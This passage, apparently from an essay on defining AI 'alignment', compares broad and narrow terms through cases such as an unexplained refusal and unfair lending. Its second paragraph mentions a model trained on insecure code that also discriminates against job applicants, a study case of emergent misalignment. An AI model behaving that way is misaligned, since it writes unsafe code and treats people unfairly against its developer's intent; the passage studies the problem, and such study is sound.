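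The broad term does not easily cover the unexplained refusal. Korinek and Balwit's subtypes concern a system's goals and their effects on people's welfare, and neither quite fits a woman who has received the right decision but no reasons. One could add a third subtype for explanations, but then somebody will want a fourth, and the term will expand toward covering all values. Nyrup's approach handles the case more neatly because he can place it in the wider class without changing the meaning of "alignment".

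A general term is most useful for the model trained on insecure code. A researcher who regards both insecure code and discrimination as possible signs of misalignment is more likely to examine the model's programming exercises and also ask it about job applicants than someone who thinks about only one of these problems. She still needs the specific terms to report her findings, because models with the same overall rate of misalignment can behave badly in quite different ways. The broad and narrow terms work equally well here, because the developer wanted neither the insecure code nor the discrimination in ordinary use.

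Every approach to defining alignment depends on people using the term carefully. Subtypes help only if people name them, and people tend to drop the qualifiers. Christiano himself often says just "alignment" when he means intent alignment. A narrow definition has the same weakness, because a customer who hears that a model is aligned won't know that the term doesn't cover whether the model is unfair to other people.

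Avoiding general terms is also difficult, since people who give up one usually adopt another. After Vance's speech, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI* that "responsible AI" was a better phrase than "AI safety". But the harmful uses he wants to eliminate include deepfake pornography, misinformation, unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive apps, so his term is also very broad.

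Christiano prefers to use "AI safety" for reducing any negative impact of AI, "AI existential safety" for reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe, and "alignment" for a particular technical problem. This compromise might satisfy both Yudkowsky, who wants separate names, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want a broad field. Unfair lending by a model would then be a safety problem whatever the bank wanted, but an alignment problem only if the model wasn't trying to do what the bank wanted. A regulator wouldn't need either term to ask the bank why it keeps refusing people who pay their debts.
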